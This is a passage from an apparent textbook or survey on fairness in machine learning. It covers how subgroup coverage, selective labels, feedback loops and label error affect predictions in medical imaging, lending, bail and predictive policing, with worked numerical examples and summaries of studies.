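Every group in Rolf and colleagues' experiments gained something from better coverage. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked at many more groups in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* and found some that gained nothing.

They used four data sets: handwritten digits coloured red or green, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or not. For each data set, they trained a base model on a random sample, then fine-tuned it by training it on further examples. For every attribute, such as sex or the angle of an X-ray, they made eleven fine-tuning sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated the fine-tuning nine times for each mix.

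The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on cases with the outcome and accuracy on cases without it. They fitted a straight line through the eleven results. A slope of 0.10 means balanced accuracy for a group is about 10 percentage points higher when all the fine-tuning data come from that group than when none do. In the three real data sets, slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table shows some of these slopes, averaged over the two groups of each attribute.

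| Data | Attribute | Slope, whole network fine-tuned | Slope, only last layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Skin lesions | Place on the body | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Skin lesions | Random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Comments | Mentions race | 0.037 | 0.004 |
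| Comments | Random split | 0.008 | −0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Random split | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The random splits divide the data into two groups that differ only by chance, so their true slope should be zero. In the skin and comment data, their slopes were about 0.01 above or below zero, so slopes of that size are best treated as noise. The slopes for image source, place on the body and sexual orientation are far too large to treat as noise.

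The same attribute can also matter in one task and not in another. The slope for sex was 0.058 for skin lesions and 0.004 for chest X-rays, so neither data set is enough to conclude whether medical models in general need a balance of men and women.

The slopes probably understate how much coverage can matter, because the base model had already been trained on data from both groups before fine-tuning. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, coverage affected the loss (the quantity that training minimises) about ten times as much as when they fine-tuned only the last layer.

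These results are consistent with the scaling law, in which a group that gains nothing from its own examples has a σ close to 0. But the law is very hard to fit when σ is that small. The researchers fitted it to the chest X-ray data and estimated σ as 0 for women and 278 for men, with a standard deviation of 647. They used straight lines instead because the power-law fits were so unstable.

#### Three explanations that don't always hold

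Alloula and colleagues found that extra data did not consistently help a group most when the group was scarce in the original training data, when the model performed poorly on it, or when one outcome was much more common than the other among its members, although developers often assume that it does. For example, patients with medical devices visible in their X-rays made up less than a quarter of the data, but increasing their share of the fine-tuning data did not improve predictions for them.

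The assumptions did not fail everywhere, though. In the comment data, the effect of coverage was closely correlated with the base model's accuracy on a group (0.93) and with the balance of outcomes (−0.95). In the chest X-rays it was moderately correlated with accuracy (0.52), and in the skin images it was not clearly related to any of the three. Each data set had only 10 to 22 groups, so these correlations are rough. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that none of these rules of thumb can safely be carried over from one data set to another.

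### How a network represents the groups

Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer makes the prediction from this list. If X-rays of men and women with the same disease have similar representations, then a rule that the last layer learns from men will also work for women. If the representations are far apart, the last layer needs examples from both. They hypothesize that each group's coverage in the training data matters to the extent that the pretrained network separates the groups in this way.

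The coloured digits are the clearest example. The task was to tell odd numbers from even ones, so a network had to recognise the digit but could ignore its colour. The representations of digits below five and digits of five or more were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on either range of digits dropped sharply when its share of the fine-tuning data fell, whereas changing the mix of colours made almost no difference. All these groups were equally common, had equal shares of odd and even numbers, and started with equal accuracy, so the three usual explanations would have predicted no difference between colour and digit range.

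The researchers measured separation by total variation distance, which is 0 when two groups have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap at all. They compared only cases with the same label, so that a difference in disease rates would not count as separation. They also proved a theorem about it. If the distance between two groups is at most ε for each label, then changing the mix of groups can change accuracy for either group by at most

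2ε + the change in overall accuracy

For example, if ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by 0.002, no group's accuracy can change by more than 0.062. This is because any last layer must treat two groups almost alike when they overlap almost completely, so accuracy in one group cannot move far from overall accuracy.

The theorem assumes that there are two possible outcomes, that the network's representation is fixed so only the last layer changes, that the two training sets differ only in their mix of groups, and that both models are tested on the same population. Because it gives only an upper limit on sensitivity to coverage, it rules out high sensitivity for groups that are close together but does not imply it for groups that are far apart.

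The limit is also loose. Most of the calculated limits were between 0 and 0.25, while the largest accuracy slope with only the last layer fine-tuned was 0.020. For the skin images, the limit was above 0.5 even for random splits, because small samples inflate the measured distance. The calculated limits are not strictly guaranteed either. The theorem uses the distance between whole representations, but the researchers calculated the distance for each number in a representation separately and took the average, which can be much smaller.

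Most of the support for the hypothesis therefore comes from the experiments. Across the real data sets, groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to coverage, and the pattern also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. The correlations in those two settings ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. With only five to ten attributes in each data set, the lower correlations could easily be due to chance.

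To test whether separation was the cause, the researchers retrained the X-ray model with a penalty for separating front and side views. The measured distance fell by 13%, and the average accuracy slope across five attributes fell from 0.010 to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty may have made the model insensitive to coverage by removing useful information about disease, so this is only preliminary evidence that separation is the cause.

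If the hypothesis holds up, it is more practical than the scaling law, because a developer can measure separation on one existing model before deciding which data to collect, rather than training many models on different mixes. But this measurement can mislead if the groups are too broad. A model may be insensitive to the mix of white and non-white patients and still need more examples of a particular non-white ethnic group.

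### Men, women and chest X-rays

Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether chest X-ray models need training data with balanced numbers of men and women. In *Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) trained models on different mixes of the sexes and found that the models did worse for whichever sex was under-represented. Many researchers took this as evidence that balancing a data set is a good default.

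Later work did not always find the same effect. Alloula and colleagues cite two studies in which accuracy on women's images stayed the same, and sometimes fell, as women's share of the training data rose. Weng and colleagues (2023) studied chest X-rays, and Čevora and colleagues (2025) studied the outlining of organs in abdominal scans.

The experiments by Alloula and colleagues fit the second position better. They trained models to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Changing the fine-tuning data from no women to only women changed accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, even when they adjusted the whole network. The angle of the X-ray had an effect roughly eight times as large. This would make sense if the signs of fluid look much the same in men and women but differ between front and side views.

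This result does not settle the dispute, because the base model had already learned from more than 33,000 X-rays of both sexes. A model that starts without any X-rays of women has more to learn from them, which may partly explain why Larrazabal and colleagues found a larger effect. The result also concerns only one disease, pleural effusion. The balance of the sexes could matter for other findings, for instance because breast tissue might obscure them more.

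The dispute does rule out a universal rule. Balancing men and women is a reasonable precaution when it takes few resources. But on this evidence, a hospital that has to choose between collecting more images of women and more side views would do better to collect the side views.

### Do large pretrained models escape the problem?

Many developers now adapt a foundation model to their task instead of training a model from scratch. A foundation model is a large network that someone else has trained on a huge and varied dataset. That dataset might include enough examples of every group that it doesn't matter how well the developer's own data covers them.

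Alloula and colleagues tested this with two foundation models for radiology, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. They trained a new final layer for each model on 16,000 chest X-rays in different mixes. Balancing views or scanner types improved average accuracy across the groups by 2 to 3 percentage points compared with leaving one group out. Balancing men and women, or racial groups, had little effect. So pretraining did not entirely remove the need for coverage, but the remaining need was mainly for different views and scanner types.

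That experiment varied only the data used to adapt the models, so it cannot show whether the models were already worse for some groups because those groups were scarce in the original million images.

#### Missed disease in chest X-rays

A finished foundation model can make more errors for some groups than for others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined CheXzero in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. The model learned from chest X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, without disease labels. A user types a statement such as "The patient has pneumonia", and the model calculates how well the statement matches the image.

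On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero was about as accurate as three board-certified radiologists, or better. But how often it missed disease varied more between groups than it did for the radiologists. On the MIMIC data set of 357,167 images from a Boston hospital, it wrongly classed women, black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than others. It made this mistake even more often for black women.

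The pattern also appeared in other countries. On a Spanish data set, the researchers looked at 48 findings that the model could detect reasonably well. For 31 of them, the rate of missed cases differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points. For 45 of them, it differed between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points. The most extreme gaps were for findings with few cases. The largest gap between the sexes, 24 points, was for a finding with only 102 cases in total.

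A shortage of examples doesn't explain the differences in CheXzero's error rates between groups well. The model was trained on MIMIC, where 48% of the images are of women. The difference by age is even harder to explain this way. MIMIC has similar numbers of images of women aged 18 to 40 (25,350) and women over 80 (29,209), but the rates at which the model wrongly classed them as healthy differed by about 20 percentage points.

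Different rates of disease may account for part of this gap. In the MIMIC images that Alloula and colleagues used, 16% of patients under 60 had pleural effusion, compared with 28% of older patients. Even the best possible predictor would then tend to miss more disease in young patients and raise fewer false alarms for them. Yang and colleagues did find that groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. The MIMIC labels are another possible source of error, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports.

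CheXzero's representation also contains much information about patients' demographics. A simple model could use it to identify women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and black patients with 0.78. The radiologists, looking at the same 480 images, did little better than chance at identifying race. If the hypothesis about representations is right, groups that are this easy to tell apart could be sensitive to how well the training data covers them. But the network may contain this information without using it to detect disease, and Yang and colleagues did not test this by retraining the model on a different mix of patients.

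They compared CheXzero with a conventional model trained on disease labels, which had similar overall accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on MIMIC test images, but generally larger ones on data from other hospitals. Learning from reports instead of labels may therefore reduce unequal errors at the hospital that supplied the training data, but not at others.

#### Accents

The same question applies to speech models, because recordings of some accents are much easier to collect than others. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study, published in November 2026, of Google and OpenAI models that scored speakers in interviews and tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers even when everyone read the same script, so differences in what people said cannot explain the gap.

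Other recent studies have found smaller effects. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares how three speech models answer people with six accents, using another AI model to judge the answers. One model's answers to Eastern European speakers scored 0.59 points lower for helpfulness than those to speakers with a southern British accent. For the model with the best answers overall, the spread across accents was 0.14 points. The answers were about equally polite to everyone. When the judge picked the best and worst answers from a set instead of scoring them, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

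*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) covers nine models and finds them relatively robust to demographic differences such as the speaker's gender, but very sensitive to the language of a question and the order of the answer options. In one set of results for English questions, accuracy ranged only from 78.75% to 80.50% across American, British and Indian voices, while reversing the order of the options lowered accuracy by 1 to 5.25 percentage points. These results are compatible with the Washington study, because a model can apparently understand several accents about equally well and still treat speakers differently when it has to judge them.

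The Washington experiment is good evidence that a speaker's voice changes the score, but it doesn't show that a shortage of Chinese and Nigerian voices in training is the reason, because the researchers compared speakers, not training sets. To test that, someone would have to train the same model on different mixes of accents, as Alloula and colleagues did with X-rays, and outsiders cannot do this with Google's or OpenAI's models. The models might instead have learned the penalty from people who gave lower marks to speakers with these accents. If so, adding more recordings marked the same way would not help, just as adding more records of women did not help Suresh and Guttag's hiring model.

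## What goes wrong when past decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded?

More records of a group improve predictions about that group only if the people recorded resemble those the model will assess. They often don't when the data have selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determined whose outcomes became known. A court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. A hospital usually confirms a blocked artery only in patients whom a doctor sent for an invasive test. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) formalised this difficulty for machine learning, using bail as its main example.

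*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) recounts that medical researchers have known about a version of this problem since at least 1978 and call it verification bias. Suppose a quick test is positive for 60 of 100 patients who have a disease. Doctors order the definitive test for 90% of the patients with a positive result and 10% of those with a negative one. They confirm the disease in 54 patients whom the quick test caught and 4 whom it missed, so the quick test seems to catch 93% of cases (54 of 58) when it really catches 60%. In another group, where doctors follow up half of the negative results, the same test seems to catch only 73%. An audit would report a gap between the groups even though the test works equally well in both.

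Testing a model on held-out records does not reveal the problem either. As D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, those records come from the decision system that the model is supposed to improve.

### What the decision-maker knew

Some selection is easy to correct. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, half of them with steady jobs. The bank approves 80% of those with steady jobs, of whom 5% default, and 20% of the others, of whom 15% default. Among the 500 approved applicants there are 35 defaults, or 7%. If the bank chose at random among people with the same job status, the approved applicants in each group are typical of that group. An analyst can then count each approved applicant with a steady job 1.25 times and each of the others 5 times to represent the people the bank rejected. This gives an estimated default rate of 10%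 for all applicants, which is correct.

This correction works only if the bank approved some applicants in every category. If it had rejected everyone without a steady job, there would be no outcomes for that group to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the decision-maker had no extra information.

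Selection is harder to correct for when it depends on facts that only the decision-maker saw. Perhaps the loan officer learned in conversation which applicants without steady jobs were about to start one, and rejected the others without steady jobs. The 400 she rejected might then have defaulted at 30%. The true rate for all applicants would be 16%, but the bank's files would be the same as before and the weighted estimate would still be 10%. If she had instead turned people down out of prejudice, the rejected applicants might have been as reliable as the approved ones, or more so, and the bank could not tell from its files which had happened.

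### How wide is the range of possible answers?

An analyst can calculate the lowest and highest default rates that fit the records even without knowing why the bank rejected people. Suppose 1,000 people from group B apply, 200 get loans and 20 of those default. If none of the 800 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the rate for the whole group is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If all 800 would have defaulted, the rate is 820 in 1,000, or 82%. The range is 80 percentage points wide because 80% of the outcomes are missing, and it would be just as wide with ten times as many applications if the bank still rejected 80% of them.

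Assumptions about the rejected applicants narrow it.

| Assumption about the 800 rejected applicants | Default rate if the bank had approved everyone |
|---|---|
| None | 2% to 82% |
| They would default at least as often as approved applicants | 10% to 82% |
| At least as often, and at most twice as often | 10% to 18% |
| At least as often, and at most 1.5 times as often | 10% to 14% |
| Exactly as often | 10% |

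Additional data can also narrow the range of possible default rates. Blattner and Nelson, for example, looked up rejected mortgage applicants' other debts. If such records existed for 600 of the 800 rejected applicants, and 90 of those 600 had defaulted elsewhere, the range would be 11% to 31%, provided that defaulting on another debt is a good stand-in for defaulting on the loan they were refused. Differences between loan officers can help too. If applications are assigned to officers at random, every officer sees similar applicants. If one officer approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 90 of those approved default, the range for the whole group narrows to between 9% and 49%.

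Comparisons between groups are even less certain, because both groups have missing outcomes. Suppose the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A, and 60 of them default. The recorded default rate is then 10% in both groups. Without assumptions about the rejected applicants, group A's true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, so group B's could be anywhere from 44 percentage points lower than group A's to 76 points higher. If rejected applicants in both groups default at least as often as approved ones and at most twice as often, group B's rate is between 4 points lower and 8 points higher than group A's.

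The true positive rate is even harder to estimate, because the missing outcomes affect both the number of defaulters and how many of them the model flags. Say a model flags 12 of group B's 20 recorded defaulters and 500 of its 800 rejected applicants. Its recorded true positive rate is 60%. If the only defaulters among the rejected applicants were the 300 it did not flag, the rate would be 12 of 320, or 4%. If they were the 500 it did flag, the rate would be 512 of 520, or 98%. Without further assumptions, we can learn almost nothing from these records about whether the model satisfies equal opportunity.

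#### Loans in Australia

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed methods for estimating such ranges when applicants have many features and applied them to 372,346 personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of these led to a loan, and 2.0% of the loans defaulted within five months. For a loan to be made, the bank had to approve the application and the applicant had to accept the terms, so an outcome could be missing because the applicant had a better offer elsewhere that the bank never saw.

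The researchers trained a risk score on the funded loans. They assumed that people without a loan would default at least at the same rate as borrowers with the same recorded features, and at most at some multiple of that rate. The score's AUC was 0.637 with a multiple of 1, and between 0.575 and 0.705 with a multiple of 1.5. The assumption also affects who gets credit. If the bank lent only to the least risky third of applicants, a score built to allow for a multiple of 2 would reverse the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

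The researchers also compared applicants with incomes above and below the median. On funded loans, the score's mean squared error was 24% larger for the lower-income group (0.169 against 0.136). The ranges for the two groups did not overlap until the multiple reached 1.69, so the gap would remain even with a fair amount of hidden selection. But the AUC was slightly higher for lower-income applicants (0.616 against 0.603), and the ranges already overlapped at a multiple of 1.25. The squared errors are also oddly large. If 2% of borrowers default, predicting a 2% risk for everyone would give an error of only about 0.02, so the researchers may have trained or tested the score on a sample with extra defaults. The result is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of unfairness at the bank.

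#### Lenient and strict judges

In bail decisions, researchers can narrow the range without guessing a multiple, because some judges release many more defendants than others. A method called contraction, developed by Lakkaraju and colleagues, starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because those defendants' outcomes are known. The model picks the riskiest of them to detain, in addition to those the lenient judges detained, until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. Researchers can then compare how many of the released defendants fail to appear under the model and under the stricter judge. If the judges receive similar cases, the comparison is valid even when they act on facts missing from the files.

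In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) extended the idea to differences between groups. They used 595,186 cases from New York City, where 268 bail judges were assigned almost at random within each court and period. For each judge, they calculated the share of defendants released and the share of those who then missed court or were arrested again. They extended the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, and estimated that 34.6% of white and 43.6% of black defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released.

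The researchers then trained a model on released defendants and set it to release 73% of all defendants, as the judges had. Among people who would have behaved the same way, it recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for black ones. An audit that used only released defendants gave a figure 1.2 points lower, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Leaving out detained defendants therefore hid only a small part of the gap here. But outcomes were missing for only 27% of defendants, while a bank that approves one applicant in five lacks them for 80% of applicants.

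Predicted risks can be wrong even when the distortion in the gap is small. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) report in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* that a model with a fairness adjustment and a correction for selection had 12.1% lower mean squared error than a conventional one.

#### Could a fairer model be just as accurate?

Regulators often need to know whether a lender or court could replace its model with one that is fairer and no less accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study this question using the fairness-accuracy frontier. A model is on the frontier if no alternative improves accuracy in group A, accuracy in group B or fairness between the groups without worsening one of the other two. Missing outcomes make both the model's position and the frontier uncertain. Any test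 has to make the same assumption about those outcomes when estimating the model's position and the frontier.

Their first result requires no assumption about how people were selected. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by demographic parity, which depends only on whom the model flags and so does not require outcomes. They derive a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current model on the frontier. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

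Suppose 90% of a certain type of applicant got loans in the past and 80% of those repaid. Even if everyone the bank rejected would have defaulted, 72% of all such applicants would repay, so a model that rejects this type is wrong more often than right. Accepting these applicants in equal proportions from both groups would reduce errors in each group without changing the difference in approval rates.

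For other measures of fairness and accuracy, Liu and colleagues assume that selection depends only on recorded features and that everyone had some chance of selection. Under those conditions, they can estimate the whole frontier and test whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real data. Its stronger results also depend on the first assumption, which is the harder one to defend when judges and loan officers meet people in person.

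### Heart disease that an ECG cannot show

Selective labels can make a model imprecise, and they can even reverse its ranking, so that it assigns the highest risk to the safest people. Schubert and colleagues showed how this can happen when a model predicts acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. The model uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of the condition, including many heart attacks, change the ECG in recognisable ways, but others, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, threading a tube into the heart's arteries.

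Doctors rarely order catheterisation for patients with a normal ECG unless they have another worrying sign, such as severe pain or an abnormal blood test. Suppose 10% of all patients have a form of the disease that does not affect the ECG. Among patients with an abnormal ECG, another 20% have a form that does. Doctors catheterise 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, they catheterise 90% of those with the disease, because of their other signs, and 5% of those without it.

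| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Tested patients | 135 | 900 |
| Share of tested patients with the disease | 67% | 30% |
| Share of untested patients with the disease | 1% | 30% |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG is a sign of danger. This is true for them, but among the untested patients a normal ECG is a sign of lower risk.

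The researchers looked for this pattern in emergency-department records from an urban teaching hospital. They further trained three ECG foundation models on 2,437 visits followed by catheterisation within ten days, to predict whether the patient then received a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterised patients, the models' AUC ranged from 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then tested the models on 65,854 visits that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. These patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so the researchers checked who had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within 30 days. The AUC for these patients ranged from 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

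Part of the drop may occur because predicting surgery is different from predicting later events. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained models to predict different diagnoses, one per model, using ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing where every patient in the data had had their coronary arteries examined. The table shows how well these models ranked patients at the first hospital by their risk of an event within 30 days.

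| Diagnosis the model learned to predict | AUC, catheterised patients | AUC, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG change (STEMI) | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that change (NSTEMI) | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.402 | 0.310 |

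Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of unstable-angina scores had an event, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth. Selective testing would produce this pattern, but so could the way the model was trained. Patients with heart attacks counted as negative examples of unstable angina, so the model may have learned to give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack. That would also explain why its AUC was below 0.5 even for catheterised patients. It would not explain why the first three models failed, because their training would not have taught them to score heart attacks low.

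In a simulation, the ECG and a diagnosis that combined two forms of disease were not enough to correct the model's predictions for untested patients. Without any correction, the AUC among these patients was 0.378, and weighting patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the ECG alone, did not change it. Weighting by their true chance of being tested, which also depended on what the doctors had seen, raised it to 0.638. Training only on the form of disease visible in the ECG also gave 0.638, but hospitals can do this only if their records distinguish the two forms.

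Schubert and colleagues did not report results by race or sex. If doctors need stronger evidence before they test members of one group, that group's tested patients would be less like its untested ones, and the distortion could be greater. The study does not show whether this happens.

### Police patrols and feedback

In the examples so far, people made the decisions that filtered the records. When an organisation acts on a model's predictions, those predictions also filter the model's future training data. For instance, predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes enter the records the software uses for its next predictions.

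Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this loop with a simple model. One officer patrols two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day goes as follows:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and goes to the neighbourhood that matches its colour.
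2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the neighbourhood's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Patrols should be proportional to crime, so two neighbourhoods with equal crime rates should each get half. In the urn model, the long-run share is instead random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start, which represent the old records. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. With 30 red balls for A and 10 black balls for the other neighbourhood, A receives 75% of patrols on average, however long the process runs. An imbalance in the old records never corrects itself, because the officer collects too little evidence from the neighbourhood with fewer patrols.

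If the crime rates differ even slightly, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets every patrol. With a crime rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get about 52% of patrols. But when the urn holds equal numbers of red balls (for A) and black balls (for B), the officer adds on average 1.1 black balls for each red one. That makes visits to B more likely, so the next additions favour B even more.

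This result describes the limit after infinitely many days, and the approach can be extremely slow. Without random variation, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour would send about 56% of patrols to B by the time it held 1,000 red balls. Reaching 90% would take more than three trillion recorded crimes. Patrols could concentrate in one neighbourhood much faster under a different rule. PredPol, a commercial system that Ensign and colleagues also examine, directs officers to the areas with the highest predicted rates. If the officer in the urn model always went to the neighbourhood with more balls, the one ahead on the first day would get every patrol from then on.

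Residents also report crimes, and these reports arrive no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for how much the reports help. For crime rates of 10% and 11%, the formula gives these long-run shares.

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% (the correct share) |

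Reports therefore weaken the runaway effect considerably, but they do not remove it as long as the system also counts crimes that police discover. The researchers also propose giving less weight to discoveries in places the police visit more often. In their model, this lets the system learn the true crime rates.

The model assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in exact proportion to how much there is. If people in one neighbourhood distrust the police and report less, even a system that uses only reports will learn the wrong rates. The model also has only two neighbourhoods, with fixed crime rates, and leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. It proves that feedback can cause a runaway effect but does not measure how large the effect is in a real city.

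#### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, had already tried PredPol's published algorithm on real police records from Oakland, California. After a crime is recorded, the algorithm temporarily raises the predicted crime rate nearby, somewhat as an earthquake model predicts aftershocks. To find out how selective the police records were, they estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching Oakland's demographics.

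By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as other areas. The researchers then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 to see which places it would have flagged for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. The researchers write that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

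That first simulation did not include feedback, so selective records alone were enough to produce most of the racial disparity. In the second, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the extra crimes back into it. Compared with the first simulation, the predicted crime rate in targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

The 20% was an assumption, so the second simulation shows the direction of the effect rather than its likely size. The survey-based estimate also assumes that people in Oakland use drugs at the same rates as demographically similar people elsewhere, so it could miss real differences between neighbourhoods. It counts drug users, whereas police drug records can include dealing.

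The study also does not describe actual use of the software in Oakland, where police turned predictive policing down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. In *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, Mic reports that PredPol said it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol thus accepts the main point about selective records. The Oakland simulation does not show how large the problem is for burglary or car theft, which victims often report themselves.

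### Checking fairness while the model is in use

A lender that regularly retrains its model might measure fairness after each round of loans to catch such problems. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this fails if the lender checks only the people it accepted. Suppose each group has 100 applicants who would repay, and the lender accepts 80 of them in group A and 40 in group B. The true equal-opportunity gap, which is the difference between these acceptance rates, is 40 percentage points. But the lender records repayment only for people it accepted, so the acceptance rate among recorded repayers is 100% in both groups and the measured gap is always zero.

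The lender could instead use a second model to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Errors in those predictions then distort the comparison. If the lender wants to compare the shares of applicants who would repay, the distortion in each group is

share rejected × average prediction error among the rejected

Suppose the same share of each group would repay. The lender rejects 20% of group A and underestimates those applicants' repayment rate by 5 points, which lowers its estimate for the whole group by 1 point. It rejects 60% of group B and underestimates their rate by 10 points, which lowers that group's estimate by 6 points. The lender would then measure a 5-point gap where none exists. Conversely, an algorithm designed to minimise the measured gap may end up rejecting people in a way that makes the prediction errors cancel out a real gap.

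Valdrighi and colleagues therefore limit both the measured gap and an estimate of how wrong the predictions for rejected people could be. Their algorithm also encourages accepting a wider range of applicants, which supplies some of the missing outcomes. In partly simulated environments, it nearly matched the fairness and performance of an algorithm with access to every outcome. But the method assumes that decisions depend only on recorded features and group membership. This is reasonable when an algorithm makes every decision, but not when a loan officer can overrule it after talking to the applicant.

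## What happens when the labels are wrong more often for one group?

Label error means that a recorded outcome is wrong, whereas selective labels leave some outcomes missing. The learning algorithm uses wrong outcomes as if they were correct, so a patient who had a complication may count as an example of a patient who had none. Such mistakes mostly make predictions less precise if they are equally common in every group, but when they are more common in one group, the model can underestimate or overestimate risk for that whole group.

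### Random and one-sided errors

Random label error changes labels with the same probability whoever the person is. If clerks flip one label in ten, a true risk *r* appears in the records as

0.1 + 0.8*r*

because 90% of the patients with a complication keep the right label and 10% of those without one get a false one. This pulls every risk towards 50%. The model still ranks patients in the right order, and patients with the same true risk get the same score in both groups. But low risks move much further than high ones. If 5% of group A and 40% of group B have complications, the records will show 14% and 42%, so the model will nearly triple group A's average risk and hardly change group B's.

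Label error is differential when its rate or direction differs between groups. Suppose the hospital records every complication in group A but misses a quarter of those in group B, perhaps because more of group B's patients go to another hospital when something goes wrong after discharge. If the hospital records no false complications, the recorded risk in group B is three quarters of the true risk.

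| True risk | Recorded risk if clerks flip one label in ten | Recorded risk in group B if the hospital misses a quarter of its complications |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 3.75% |
| 10% | 18% | 7.5% |
| 18% | 24.4% | 13.5% |
| 24% | 29.2% | 18% |
| 40% | 42% | 30% |

Suppose the hospital gives extra monitoring to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 18%. With the random errors, the model would flag patients in both groups whose true risk is at least 10%, which wastes resources but treats the groups alike. With the one-sided errors, a model calibrated to the records flags patients in group A whose true risk is at least 18%, but patients in group B only if their true risk is at least 24%. Patients in group B with a true risk between 18% and 24% therefore miss out on monitoring that patients in group A with the same risk would get.

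Held-out records miss the same quarter of complications, so the model would look perfectly calibrated for both groups when tested on them.

If the hospital knew that it was missing a quarter of group B's complications, it could lower the group's cut-off to 13.5%, provided the law allowed separate cut-offs. This works only if the hospital is equally likely to miss each complication in group B. If it mostly misses complications in patients who live far away, the model will also rank group B's patients in the wrong order, and no single cut-off can correct that.

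Whether too many or too few positive labels hurt a group depends on what happens to the people the model flags. Unrecorded complications deprive group B of help. In a bail model, a high score can keep someone in jail, so labels harm a group when they overstate how often its members offend.

### Predicting the cost of care instead of the need for it

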